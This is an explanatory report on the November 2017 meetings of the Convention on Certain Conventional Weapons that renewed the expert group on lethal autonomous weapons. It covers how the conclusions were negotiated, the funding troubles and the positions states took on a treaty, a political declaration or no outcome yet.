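# The November 2017 CCW meeting that renewed the expert group on autonomous weapons

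## How the talks on autonomous weapons reached November 2017

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty through which states ban or restrict weapons that cause soldiers needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Since 2014 its members have also used it to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which campaigners call "killer robots". In December 2016 they gave a group of governmental experts ten days in 2017 for these talks, but the group was able to use only five. On 22–24 November 2017 the members met in Geneva and renewed the decision, giving the group ten days in 2018 to continue.

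### The treaty and its rules

The CCW dates from 1980. Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe it as an umbrella treaty. The rules on particular weapons sit in separate agreements called protocols, and the parties can add a protocol when a new weapon worries them. By 2017 there were five:

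- Protocol I prohibits weapons whose fragments do not show up on an X-ray of the human body.
- Protocol II regulates landmines, booby traps and similar devices.
- Protocol III limits the use of incendiary weapons.
- Protocol IV prohibits the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons.
- Protocol V deals with explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells.

At the end of 2017 the treaty had 125 members, formally called "High Contracting Parties". Not all of them had accepted every protocol.

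Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite Protocol IV, the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. States adopted it in 1995, before any army had deployed such lasers. (Davis and Verbruggen date it to 1996, when the conference that produced it ended.) Panama cited it as a precedent on 13 November 2017 (Acheson, *Confronting reality*, 2017). China had also named it in 2016 as a model for a binding agreement on the use of LAWS, according to *Humanitarian arms control regimes*, by Davis, Boulanin and colleagues. States appear to have complied with the protocol. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the parties welcomed the absence of any confirmed use of blinding lasers. The analogy is loose, though, because a blinding laser is one kind of device with one effect, while autonomy is a feature that very different weapons can have to very different degrees.

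The parties take decisions at an annual meeting, or every fifth year at a larger Review Conference. They work by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. Before the annual meeting of November 2017, the chair, Ambassador Matthew Rowland of the United Kingdom, consulted governments about adding an agenda item on the harm that conventional weapons do in areas full of civilians. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that there was no consensus on his revised agenda, so the meeting used the earlier version. Davis and Verbruggen blame the deadlock in many CCW discussions partly on states that exploit the consensus rule. Governments that wanted more than the CCW could agree on have sometimes acted outside it. Just Security's *CCW Review Conference* (2016), a commentary on a law and policy website, traces the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty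 against cluster munitions to failures inside the CCW.

The expert group discusses proposals and makes recommendations to the annual meeting, which makes the decisions. All CCW parties belong to the group, and other states, international organisations, academics and campaigners may attend, according to *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The group is therefore larger than the small panel of specialists its name suggests. Both bodies need consensus, so a government that dislikes a proposal can block it in either one.

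### What counted as an autonomous weapon

In 2017, states had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Davis and colleagues give the usual description: a weapon that could select and attack targets, including people, without the direct involvement of a human operator. Norway offered a similar description at the November session. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a deliberately broad working definition, based on autonomy in "critical functions" such as targeting. *Losing control* (Acheson, 2017) reports that ICRC lawyer Kathleen Lawand explained that this definition was a baseline for discussion and did not identify which weapons states should regulate.

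Autonomous weapons are hard to define because some existing weapons fit the usual description. Missile defences, sentry guns and loitering munitions (which circle an area until they find a target) can pick out and attack targets once someone has switched them on. Just Security counted roughly 30 countries that had made or used such weapons since 1980. Up to 2016, the CCW talks had set them aside to concentrate on more futuristic machines. A definition could therefore be broad enough to cover equipment that armies already owned or narrow enough to cover only weapons that nobody had yet built.

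### From informal talks to a formal group

The annual meeting of 2013 put autonomous weapons on the CCW's programme. The first talks took place on 13–16 May 2014. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called them the first multilateral meeting on such weapons in *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014). The campaign is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Further meetings followed in April 2015 and April 2016. All three meetings were informal. Outside experts gave presentations, delegations responded, and the chair wrote a report on his own responsibility that did not bind any government.

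The 2016 meeting, under Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany, had the additional power to agree recommendations by consensus for the Review Conference that December, as UNODA notes. Biontino found that delegations generally accepted that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applied to them in full. A shared view was also emerging that it would be morally unacceptable to let a machine decide over life and death. Davis and colleagues describe several long rounds of negotiation over whether to set up a formal group, with China and Russia the most doubtful. Delegations settled on the cautious wording that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" one.

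At the Review Conference of 12–16 December 2016, only Russia still called a formal group premature. According to Just Security, the outcome was in doubt until Friday afternoon, and the parties reached consensus only because Russia abstained. Under the consensus rule, a state can let a decision pass without supporting it.

The conference created the group in Decision 1. The group was to meet for ten days in 2017, in two one-week sessions, and report to that year's annual meeting. Amandeep Singh Gill, India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, would chair it. The new format doubled the time given to the subject each year and gave governments a larger role and outside experts a smaller one. But the group's mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", and it did not authorize the group to negotiate a treaty. Just Security noted that the expert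 group behind Protocol V did have authority to negotiate. That difference weakens the Campaign's frequent argument that earlier CCW expert groups had led to new protocols.

The mandate put two subjects first: the characteristics of LAWS, together with a working definition, and the way international law, IHL in particular, applies to them. The group was also to examine:

- compliance with human rights law, where it applies;
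- who is accountable, in law and in politics, for what the weapons do;
- the moral questions they raise;
- their effect on stability and security, within regions and worldwide;
- whether they would lower the threshold for armed conflict;
- the risk of an arms race;
- the risk of proliferation, including to and by armed groups outside state control;
- related risks from cyber operations.

For ten days of meetings this was a great deal.

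### How the group lost half its time

The group's first session was scheduled for 24–28 April 2017 if the money was in place by 1 March, and for 21–25 August if not. Rowland warned several times that unpaid contributions would force him to cancel meetings. The session moved to August, and Rowland then cancelled it.

There were two causes. The parties pay for CCW meetings in assessed shares, and some had not paid. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), an account of the November 2017 meetings, Brazil accounted for the vast majority of the debt and had paid nothing since 2010. The UN had also changed its accounting practice to require that funds for a meeting be available 90 days before it began, as the parties had acknowledged at the Review Conference. Arrears that might once have left a bill to settle afterwards could now prevent the meeting from happening. The sum at stake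 was small, as Just Security put the cost of the group's two weeks at roughly $277,000.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2017* (2017), a review of the year, attributed the cancellation "ostensibly" to lack of funds. The word suggests another motive, but the review names none, and lack of funds is enough to explain the cancellation. Financial problems also prevented the preparatory expert meetings on mines and on explosive remnants of war, which had nothing to do with autonomous weapons. Brazil paid later in the year, after an appeal from the Campaign, and Wareham credits that payment with making the November session possible. The annual meeting then adopted a set of financial measures for the CCW.

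On 21 August, the day the postponed session should have opened, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, published an open letter to the CCW in which more than 100 founders and directors of robotics and AI companies called for urgent action. Gill said it was regrettable that 18 months had passed without a formal discussion of the subject.

### The session of 13–17 November 2017

The group finally met in the week before the annual meeting. Wareham counted 86 participating countries. *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (Teicher, 2025), written by an adviser to the ICT4Peace Foundation, which took part, also gives 86. The Campaign's review of the year gives 91 and does not explain the difference. The lower figure is better supported, though neither comes from an official attendance list.

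General statements filled Monday morning and part of Wednesday. Between these sessions, Gill held three panels with invited experts. In the first, on technology, Russia argued that autonomous weapons were still far from being deployed. The panellists replied that this was true of weapons able to comply with the law, but that crude ones, set to attack a whole category of people, were already feasible. They also seemed to agree that a ban would not hinder peaceful uses of AI.

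Tuesday morning's panel covered military effects and was the most favourable to the weapons. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Korpela of the US Military Academy argued that they might reduce civilian casualties, since better information would allow more precise attacks. Egypt asked whether biased programming could have the opposite effect, and Sierra Leone asked who would be responsible for a malfunction. Korpela repeated his case for better information but, in Acheson's account, did not address malfunctions. Lieutenant Colonel Alan Brown of the British defence ministry said that a robot in urban fighting would at present struggle to open a door, let alone tell a child from a combatant. On the afternoon panel on law and ethics, Lawand argued that the law of war addresses human beings and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine or a computer program. A fourth panel, on questions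 common to all three fields, met on Friday.

Gill had decided beforehand to steer the group away from definitions, which had stalled earlier talks. In September he circulated a short "food-for-thought" paper with broad questions about technology, military use, law and ethics. He hoped the group would reach a better shared understanding first. His own country's delegation similarly warned the session against a hasty consensus on definitions while states understood the technology so poorly.

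The choice allowed the discussion to continue, but it set aside the first item in the group's mandate, and many delegations kept raising it. Belgium had submitted a paper on how to define LAWS and the United States one on their characteristics. On the technology panel, Gill tried to keep the discussion to AI in general, but states kept returning to weapons. In his summary of the week, he reported that proposals for a working definition had failed over its scope. States disagreed on whether it should include systems already in service, cover defensive as well as offensive systems, and separate fully from partly autonomous weapons. The delay affected the larger question of a treaty, because a state could always argue that it was too soon to regulate something nobody had defined. Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov of Russia's Diplomatic Academy made that argument on the law and ethics panel.

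Much of the public record of who said what at the expert group's session of 13–17 November comes from Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2017), the fullest account, whose six issues all cover that session. The expert group's debates have no UN summary records, because the UN keeps these only for the final sessions of Review Conferences, annual meetings and the yearly conferences on two of the protocols. Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and its writer Ray Acheson openly supports a ban. Acheson sets out the opposing arguments at some length, which is a reason to trust the summaries of individual speeches, but also adds comments on them. Wareham drew on Acheson's notes, along with those of a Human Rights Watch colleague and two Harvard students, and Davis and Verbruggen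 cite the *CCW Report* for parts of their chapter, so where these accounts agree, they are often repeating the same notes. For the annual meeting that followed, the main sources are the official final report and Wareham.

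## What the meeting decided and how the text was agreed

The annual meeting of 22–24 November 2017 renewed the expert group on terms the group had recommended on 17 November. Governments had bargained over the wording mostly in the last two days of the group's session.

### The expert group's conclusions

The group's report has the UN document number CCW/GGE.1/2017/3. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, a notice from a Geneva observatory of digital policy, lists its main conclusions:

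- Every weapon system is fully subject to IHL, and this covers the "potential development and use" of LAWS.
- States remain responsible for any new weapon system that they deploy in armed conflict.
- The technologies have civilian as well as military uses, so the group's work should not hamper civilian research, development and use.

These were modest points. Delegations had generally accepted by 2016 that IHL applied in full. The conclusion on responsibility means that a government cannot blame the machine for an unlawful attack, but it does not settle whether a commander, an operator or a programmer would be held responsible.

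The group also named three areas of work for 2018. According to Wareham, delegations negotiated this part of the report more heavily than any other:

1. The group would discuss how to characterise the systems under consideration, so that states came to share an understanding of the main concepts.
2. It would assess how humans and machines interact when states develop, deploy and use the technology.
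3. It would identify possible options for dealing with the humanitarian and security challenges, "without prejudging policy outcomes and taking into account past, present and future proposals".

"Characterisation" allowed delegations to work towards a definition without having to adopt one. They could list the typical features of an autonomous weapon and decide later exactly which weapons the definition would cover. The third area left every outcome open, from a treaty to no new measure.

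### How delegations negotiated the text

Gill presented his first draft on Thursday 16 November and a second on Friday. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists both drafts, the final conclusions and, as a separate annex, Gill's summary of the discussions. Mexico and Pakistan had asked him to make clear that he was issuing the summary on his authority alone, so that no government would be responsible for it.

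*In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson, 2017) covers Thursday's debate on the draft almost paragraph by paragraph. China raised the most objections. It doubted that there was consensus on the conclusions, but would accept them if other states were content. It also objected that the draft named non-governmental organisations and universities and described them as participants rather than observers. Gill replied that this was past practice, and most of the states that spoke on the point supported him.

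The sharpest exchange began when China asked Gill to delete the paragraph on IHL. Acheson briefly noted China's reason, that IHL might prevent such weapons, but the note is hard to interpret. Switzerland replied that deleting the paragraph would raise doubts about whether IHL applied to some weapons, and that the paragraph did not legitimise any weapon. The second point suggests some delegations feared that saying IHL governs autonomous weapons might imply that states can use them lawfully. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Italy, Mexico, the Netherlands and New Zealand also wanted to keep the paragraph.

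China then proposed saying that the potential development and use of such weapons "should fully comply with IHL", and adding a sentence that called on the international community to examine whether existing IHL was sufficient. New Zealand preferred the original wording and said that any new version needed "must" instead of "should". The United States thought it premature to focus on how the law might evolve. The group kept the statement that IHL applies fully, which describes a duty states already have, whereas "should comply" could be read as an aspiration.

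States also disagreed about the word "potential". France wanted to remove a reference to whether autonomous weapons existed yet, and China, Italy and Spain agreed. Brazil and Egypt refused. They also objected to calling the systems "potential", because the group might need to consider some weapons already in service. Gill answered that without the word the text would imply that states had deployed autonomous weapons, a question he was trying to avoid. Russia wanted the word kept, and it stayed. It made little legal difference, since the conclusion covers "all weapons systems", but it helped states that regarded autonomous weapons as a matter for the future politically. The phrase also appears in the guiding principles that the group agreed in 2019, which SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reprinted in its yearbook.

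The Netherlands proposed tighter legal language on responsibility, beginning with a statement that states remained responsible for deploying any weapon system. The adopted conclusion is close to that. China wanted to replace "used" with "misused", which would apparently have narrowed the paragraph to wrongful uses, but Switzerland called the original wording essential. Brazil disliked the term "human involvement" because it seemed to prejudge the debate over what kind of human control a weapon needs. Gill said he had chosen it to avoid all the terms that delegations were promoting.

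The draft also claimed that civilian industry was driving the technology. Egypt pointed out that armed forces were driving it too and asked Gill to delete the sentence. According to *These are the droids we're looking for* (Acheson, 2017), the claim was still in the second draft, and its opponents got it removed only after that. The assurance about civilian research stayed in the text. France had thought the right to peaceful uses too obvious to need mentioning, but Brazil wanted it in writing.

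Delegations argued over each of the three areas of work. France wanted the first to refer to emerging technology instead of "systems under consideration", but Austria, Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand defended the original phrase, which stayed in the text. China asked Gill to delete the paragraph on human-machine interaction, arguing that so much detail prejudged later talks. France wanted to cut the paragraph's last two sentences or move them to the chair's summary. Austria, Brazil and Ireland opposed both ideas, and human-machine interaction remained in the text.

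The final wording on options combines several requests. Egypt asked to replace "pathways" in the draft with "options", the word used in the mandate. Switzerland, with support from at least five other states, asked the text to mention addressing the challenges that LAWS posed. Egypt, France and Italy wanted a more positive mention of the proposals that governments had submitted. Gill did not want to single out documents, and the final text refers to "past, present and future proposals" without naming any.

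Brazil was less successful. It asked the group to record that a clear majority of states supported a legally binding instrument containing prohibitions and regulations, and to mention the proposed political declaration. Opponents of a treaty could block such a sentence, and the wording about not prejudging outcomes left the matter open. Davis and Verbruggen, citing Gill's summary, report that a majority wanted to start developing concrete political and legal responses, but the summary was Gill's own document and the group had not negotiated it.

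Cuba, Egypt and Pakistan wanted the draft's last paragraph, on the mandate, to cite the recommendations of the 2016 expert meeting, which listed the subjects the group was to examine. Pakistan worried that the new conclusions mentioned only some of these subjects. Gill replied that the draft already covered the list by referring to Decision 1 of the Review Conference, and that the group was renewing the mandate, not renegotiating it. He had a practical reason for caution, since every party had accepted the old mandate in December 2016 and a new one would have needed a new consensus with one day of the session left.

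Gill issued the revised draft on Friday afternoon. Most states told him it lacked ambition and urgency, Wareham reports. Gill said that from a national perspective he shared their disappointment, but argued that it could sharpen the focus of the next year's talks. The group adopted its report by consensus at about seven that evening.

### The annual meeting and its agenda

The annual meeting opened on Wednesday 22 November, chaired by Matthew Rowland, whom the Review Conference had elected to the role the year before. According to the United Nations final report, 92 of the 125 parties took part. Egypt, which had signed the treaty but not become a party, attended as a signatory.

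The dispute over Rowland's revised agenda showed how the consensus rule worked. The Review Conference had invited him to consult governments about the proposed item on harm to civilians. He circulated the new agenda on 18 October, but it was not adopted. Davis and Verbruggen attribute this to objections from Turkey, citing a tweet by Austria's ambassador, who was on the other side of the dispute. Austria had named Turkey among the five countries with the most civilian deaths and injuries from explosive weapons. Delegations could raise the subject only under "other matters". 18 states did so, but the meeting reached no conclusions about it. The parties did agree to put a vaguer item, "emerging issues", on the agenda for 2018.

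One government could therefore keep a subject off the agenda even after all the members had asked for consultations on it. The same rule made it easier to renew the expert group unchanged than to give it a stronger mandate.

The meeting achieved little on its other business. The parties condemned any use of incendiary weapons against civilians and kept Protocol III on the agenda, but did not commit to strengthening it. They still disagreed about mines other than anti-personnel mines, and asked the next chair, Ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, to hold informal consultations on them.

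### Paragraph 34

Nearly all of the 54 states that spoke in the general debate mentioned autonomous weapons, by Wareham's count. Gill then presented the group's report and its recommended mandate. Twenty-one delegations responded, including Venezuela for the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 states, and none indicated that it would oppose the renewal. China did not speak under this item. After a long debate, mainly about money, the parties adopted their final report at about 8:20 p.m. on Friday 24 November.

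Paragraph 34 of that report contains the decision on the expert group. The parties "noted" the group's report, "welcomed" its conclusions and recommendations, and "decided" on the terms of the next round. The three verbs carry different weight:

- **Noted.** In UN usage, to note a document is to acknowledge it without approving or rejecting it. The parties therefore did not adopt the report as a whole, and they did not approve Gill's summary of the debates.
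- **Welcomed.** This expresses approval of the conclusions, including the one on IHL, but creates no legal obligation. States must obey IHL because of the treaties and customary rules that already bind them. The word is also weaker than "endorsed", which UNODA uses for what the parties did with the group's guiding principles in 2019.
- **Decided.** Only what follows this word gives instructions to the group.

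The parties worked from an advance text of the group's report. Lewis (2020), in *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States’ Views*, dates the official version to 22 December, four weeks after the meeting took note of the report.

The group was to meet in Geneva for ten days in 2018. It had also been allotted ten days in 2017 but had used only five. On 16 November, Canada, Poland and the United Kingdom had supported two weeks, while Ireland, Latvia, New Zealand and Switzerland had called two weeks the minimum. Sierra Leone had asked whether that would be enough. Few governments pressed for more, which Wareham attributed mainly to concern about the cost.

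The decision does not list subjects, but provides for the group to meet "in accordance with Decision 1" of the Review Conference and consistently with the 2016 recommendations. Cuba, Egypt and Pakistan therefore appear to have got the reference they wanted, and the full list of 2016 subjects still applied. The three areas of work were in the conclusions that the parties had welcomed. They indicated where the group should concentrate but did not narrow its mandate. The decision did not authorize the group to negotiate a treaty.

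The Review Conference's rules of procedure applied to the group, with any necessary changes. The group had to work and adopt its report by consensus, then submit the report to the annual meeting of 21–23 November 2018, which also decided by consensus. A recommendation for a treaty would therefore have had to pass both bodies without an objection. The parties also called for the widest possible participation, in line with the CCW's Sponsorship Programme, which exists partly to get more regions represented at meetings.

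Gill would remain chair "without prejudice to the principle of geographical rotation". By custom, such posts rotate among regions, and the phrase allowed India a second year without weakening another region's claim to the next turn.

### Money and the dates of the 2018 sessions

The 2017 funding failure shaped the rest of the decision. On 16 November, China had asked to make the length of the next session subject to the CCW's finances, and Gill had suggested a footnote. Paragraph 34 has a footnote under which the parties would decide the schedule "in light of the financial situation".

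The final report also sets out the dates. The first session would be on 9–13 April 2018 if all financial and budgetary conditions were met by 1 February, and on 27–31 August if not. The second would be on 27–31 August or, if the first had slipped to that week, on 12–16 November. The plan resembled the one for 2017, when the fallback session had also failed. It also risked a second session ending only five days before the annual meeting that was to consider the group's report.

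The parties also adopted 18 financial measures for all CCW meetings, one of which restated the 90-day rule on funding. For a session on 9 April, the rule required the money by 9 January, about three weeks before the 1 February deadline. The final report gives no reason for the difference.

Under a companion measure, which did not exist in 2017, the chair may respond to late payments by proposing cheaper arrangements, such as a shorter meeting, informal sessions or less interpretation. The parties must approve them, and may do so only exceptionally, to avoid a postponement or cancellation. To bring in contributions sooner, the secretariat would also send invoices earlier and publish a monthly list of who had paid. Enforcement was weak, since a party two full years in arrears was only "encouraged" to seek help from the UN's financial staff and to inform the chair, with no penalty for failing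 to pay.

Some participants wanted the talks to resume sooner than April. Article 36 (2017), a campaign group that took part in the annual meeting, urged the parties on 22 November to take the financial steps needed for a session as early as possible in 2018. In late December four CCW officeholders, from Latvia, India, France and Iraq, announced by letter that the first session would be brought forward to 19–23 February. (Wareham dates the letter to 22 December in one place and 24 December in another.) On 11 January Gill reversed the change after checking whether rooms and money were available. The February plan had been difficult from the start because the 90-day rule required the funds to be in the account by 21 November, the day before the annual meeting opened.

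The first session returned to April. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) confirms that the group met on 9–13 April and 27–31 August, this time using all ten of its days.

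## What states and campaigners wanted the talks to produce

The parties gave the expert group ten more days without agreeing what the talks should lead to. Some governments wanted a treaty, some a political declaration, and several wanted no concrete result yet. Most of them gave their reasons at the expert group's own session, in general statements on 13 and 15 November, a discussion of Gill's paper on the afternoon of 15 November, and a debate on "the way ahead" on 16 November. In that last debate 35 countries spoke, and Acheson recorded these preferences:

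| Outcome | Who supported it on 16 November |
|---|---|
| Negotiation of a binding treaty | The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) as a bloc; Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Palestine, Panama, Peru, Sri Lanka, Uganda |
| A moratorium until there is a treaty | The NAM; Chile, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru |
| A political declaration | Belgium, Italy, Latvia, Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Switzerland; Argentina, Brazil and Chile as an interim step |
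| No concrete outcome yet | China, Japan, Latvia, Russia, South Korea, United States |

France, Germany and Israel are missing because they did not speak in this debate, according to the speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017). They had set out their views the day before.

### A binding treaty

The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) made the broadest call for a treaty, which Venezuela presented on 13 November. The NAM wanted a legally binding instrument containing both prohibitions and regulations, and on 16 November it asked the group to work out the elements of one in 2018. The NAM and some other CCW parties also submitted a working paper, which Reaching Critical Will lists as *General principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (WP.10).

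Wareham describes the position of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) as new and concludes from it that most states now wanted new international law. This conclusion relies heavily on the bloc's size. India belongs to the NAM but had urged caution that same week. Other members, such as Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe, had not joined the CCW. On 16 November, 13 of the 35 countries that spoke individually called for a treaty.

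A treaty could ban autonomous weapons, regulate them, or do both. Cuba wanted one that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate semi-autonomous ones. Zambia said on 15 November that it would support an instrument to regulate or ban them. Sri Lanka backed treaty negotiations but is not on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' list of countries seeking a ban. By the end of November, that list had 22 names: Algeria, Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, Guatemala, the Holy See, Iraq, Mexico, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Panama, Peru, the State of Palestine, Uganda, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Pakistan was the first, in May 2013, and ten joined during 2016.

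Brazil, Iraq and Uganda were the additions of November 2017. Brazil's case shows how easily support for a treaty can pass for support for a ban. The list dates its call for a ban to 13 November, when it told the group that there was enough "critical mass" to develop a binding instrument. Two days later, however, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted only 20 supporters of a ban and welcomed Iraq alone as new, so it had apparently not yet included Brazil. Acheson named Brazil and Uganda as the latest to endorse a prohibition explicitly after the debate of 16 November. (The Campaign's list puts Uganda's statement on 17 November, but Uganda spoke on the 16th.)

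The 22 had less weight within the CCW than their number suggests. Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe were not parties, and the United Nations final report does not list Bolivia or Ecuador as participants, which leaves 17 of the 92 parties at the annual meeting. Even a much larger group could not have imposed a treaty, because the CCW decides by consensus, but the group's size mattered politically because it made the remaining objectors more conspicuous.

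Supporters of a ban argued mainly from the law of war. On 15 November, Brazil, Cuba and Pakistan said that autonomous weapons could not comply with international humanitarian law (Acheson, 2017, *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*). Venezuela argued that nobody could program human life and values into a machine. Argentina doubted that commanders could understand a weapon's complex programming well enough to be criminally liable for what it did. If they could not, responsibility would be spread so thinly that nobody would answer for a crime.

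They also argued that states should act early. Panama wanted a ban before the weapons existed, because developing them would create powerful interests that would later resist control. Uganda predicted that without a prohibition or moratorium, states would develop and test the weapons, and asked where, given the way the world works, those tests were most likely to happen.

Egypt and Algeria used the ban on blinding lasers to answer two common objections. Egypt noted that states had started work on that ban without first agreeing on a definition, and Algeria noted that the ban had not harmed the civilian laser industry. Egypt's point is a good answer to anyone who wanted a definition before negotiations began, but Acheson, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, acknowledged that states would still need one by the end.

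Since a treaty would take years, several states wanted a moratorium in the meantime, with all CCW parties promising not to develop or use the weapons. Egypt called for one on 15 November. Chile asked the expert group to recommend one in its report, and Panama expressed interest. The Non-Aligned Movement, Nicaragua and Peru joined them the next day. A moratorium needed the same consensus as a treaty, and states would have had to give up the weapons immediately. The annual meeting's decision does not include one.

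### A political declaration

France and Germany proposed a middle course in a joint working paper (WP.4). They considered a ban premature and instead suggested a political declaration, a code of conduct that would bind states politically but not legally, and a body of technical experts within the CCW.

On 15 November, Switzerland called a declaration a pragmatic and achievable next step that could give the talks momentum. A declaration could describe the characteristics of autonomous weapons, recall the relevant legal requirements and commit states to a certain level of human control. Belgium and Spain thought it could lead to a draft code of conduct. Latvia and Poland supported the technical body and wanted it to follow advances in the technology and report to the expert group.

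According to the think tank ECFR, Germany also wanted a joint position with France, especially after Donald Trump's election as US president, but France was unwilling to support a full ban. In ECFR's account, Germany backed the declaration as a first step.

European support for the proposal was less solid than it might appear. Wareham counts the EU as a supporter, but the *EU Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2017), delivered on 13 November, did not endorse a declaration. It said only that the group's work could lead towards best practices and policy guidelines, and noted that France and Germany had made proposals "in this regard". Italy endorsed a declaration on 16 November, but its ambassador, Mati (2017), did not mention the idea at the annual meeting a week later. Mati welcomed the expert group's conclusions and praised the CCW as the right forum because of its unique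 composition and its openness to specialised institutions and civil society.

Argentina, Brazil and Chile were willing to accept a declaration on the way to a treaty, each on its own terms:

- **Argentina** wanted the declaration to be the starting point for a binding instrument. It also proposed drawing up a list of minimum common elements from states' weapons reviews, as a possible basis for a treaty.
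- **Brazil** was open to a declaration that helped states reach a definition and committed them to the view that IHL applies.
- **Chile** wanted a solid text that reflected most states' will to go further and committed them to a moratorium.

Other supporters of a treaty were more suspicious of measures short of one. The NAM insisted that voluntary measures could not replace binding law. Panama thought that a declaration or code would leave gaps. Algeria wanted a protocol prohibiting the weapons first and other mechanisms afterwards. Cuba objected to an expert body with limited membership, and Brazil shared that concern.

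Campaigners feared that measures weaker than a treaty would make the weapons acceptable. On 15 November the Nobel Women's Initiative, led by women who have won the Nobel Peace Prize, warned that a code of conduct could legitimise research and development. That depends on what the code says. Chile's version, which included a moratorium, would have discouraged development, while a code for using the weapons responsibly would have assumed that they would exist. The fear that a declaration would replace a treaty is harder to answer, because a government content with a declaration would have had little reason to continue negotiating.

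Many supporters of a ban found the French-German proposal for a declaration too weak, but it was also opposed by some of the main military powers, which wanted no treaty at all. The United States said on 15 November that it did not support one at that time. Russia said the next day that it opposed any concrete result, even an interim one, and a political declaration in particular.

### No concrete outcome yet

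The governments that wanted open-ended talks had different reasons. The United States and Israel argued that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian as well as military benefits, including less harm to civilians and less danger to friendly forces. If they were right, an early ban could lead to more deaths. But Israel itself stressed the "futuristic nature" of the weapons, so nobody could yet test the claim. Supporters of a ban were also making a prediction when they said such weapons could never comply with the law.

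The United States said that uncontrollable machines were not a realistic subject for the CCW, since states would not develop weapons they could not control. It also argued that commanders would remain accountable for the weapons they released, because they would know from experience and testing how those weapons behaved. Israel wanted a careful, incremental approach and thought it too early even to attempt a definition.

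The United Kingdom said that it had no intention of ever developing lethal systems that could operate without human control, but it opposed a ban as premature while the weapons remained undefined. Acheson pointed out the difficulty of waiting for a definition when Israel did not want to begin work on one and either government could block consensus.

Russia objected to the pace of the talks and wanted the group to gradually write down, in "little steps", the points on which states were close to agreement. It considered the proposed definitions theoretical and incomplete and said that nobody would deploy such weapons soon. Even so, the Campaign quoted an observation from Russia's own working paper that the overwhelming majority of states rejected the loss of meaningful human control.

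Japan agreed with the United States that weapons without any human involvement were unattractive, because a commander has to obey IHL, limit harm to civilians and avoid hitting his own side. Japan wanted more discussion to build a common understanding, although on 15 November it had called the French-German paper "persuasive and valuable". South Korea also wanted to understand the subject better and considered a ban premature. Turkey opposed a ban too, but did not rule out studying whether existing law was sufficient.

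Australia made a similar argument at the annual meeting. In *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 22-24 November 2017* (2017), its delegation recognised that autonomy could be valuable to armed forces and civilians, noted the risks, and called a pre-emptive ban premature. It wanted the debate to pay more attention to how modern armed forces exercise control. The delegation considered it a "logical impossibility" for uncontrolled or unpredictable systems to have military utility or pass a weapons review.

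A sensible army would probably reject weapons that behave erratically, but it might want a machine that reliably attacks every target of a given type without a person choosing each one. The technology panel had said that crude weapons of this kind were already feasible. Several governments had promised not to acquire autonomous weapons. Wareham, speaking for the Campaign on 15 November, welcomed these promises but said that policies can expire or be replaced, so the Campaign wanted the promises written into law.

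### China and Latvia

China did not fit into a single camp. According to Acheson, it was among the states that repeated their support for a binding ban on the morning of 15 November. It said that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that could not meet IHL requirements, a narrower demand than a ban on all autonomous weapons. In the afternoon, it described a future in which fearless machines replaced soldiers in combat and wars broke out more often because attackers would have less to lose. It called for "fundamental solutions" and dismissed "interim placebos".

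The next day China rejected both a political declaration and a code of conduct, and Acheson counted it among the states that did not yet want a tangible outcome. China complained that some delegations were talking about unicorns and others about zebras and donkeys, and said the group should concentrate on a working definition.

These statements are compatible if China wanted agreed definitions first, a treaty eventually and nothing in between. In practice, that would have postponed any result. The Campaign did not count China among the 22 in 2017, but *Crunch Time* (2019), by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation in the Campaign, names China as one of four additions that brought the total to 26 after the April 2018 session.

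Latvia appears in two rows of the table because it supported both a declaration and the technical expert body, but it warned against taking action before states knew what they were acting on. It wanted states to identify common characteristics soon, and said that vague definitions might please everyone in conversation but would cause them problems "for decades". Latvia seems to have wanted a declaration to follow this work.

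### The campaigners' timetable

On 15 November the Campaign asked for at least four weeks of talks in 2018, some of them in the first half of the year. Human Rights Watch, one of its members, called the same day for states to conclude a protocol by the end of 2019 that would ban anyone from developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign also objected on moral grounds to letting machines take human life in war, policing or border control, which it called a "red line" however well the technology worked.

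Campaigners also tried to reach the public. At a side event they screened *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, funded by the Future of Life Institute and meant to show how such weapons could spread and fall into the wrong hands. Campaigners had some support from industry too. Sean Legassick of Google DeepMind told the technology panel that his company supported a ban because war is too unpredictable for weapons without human control.

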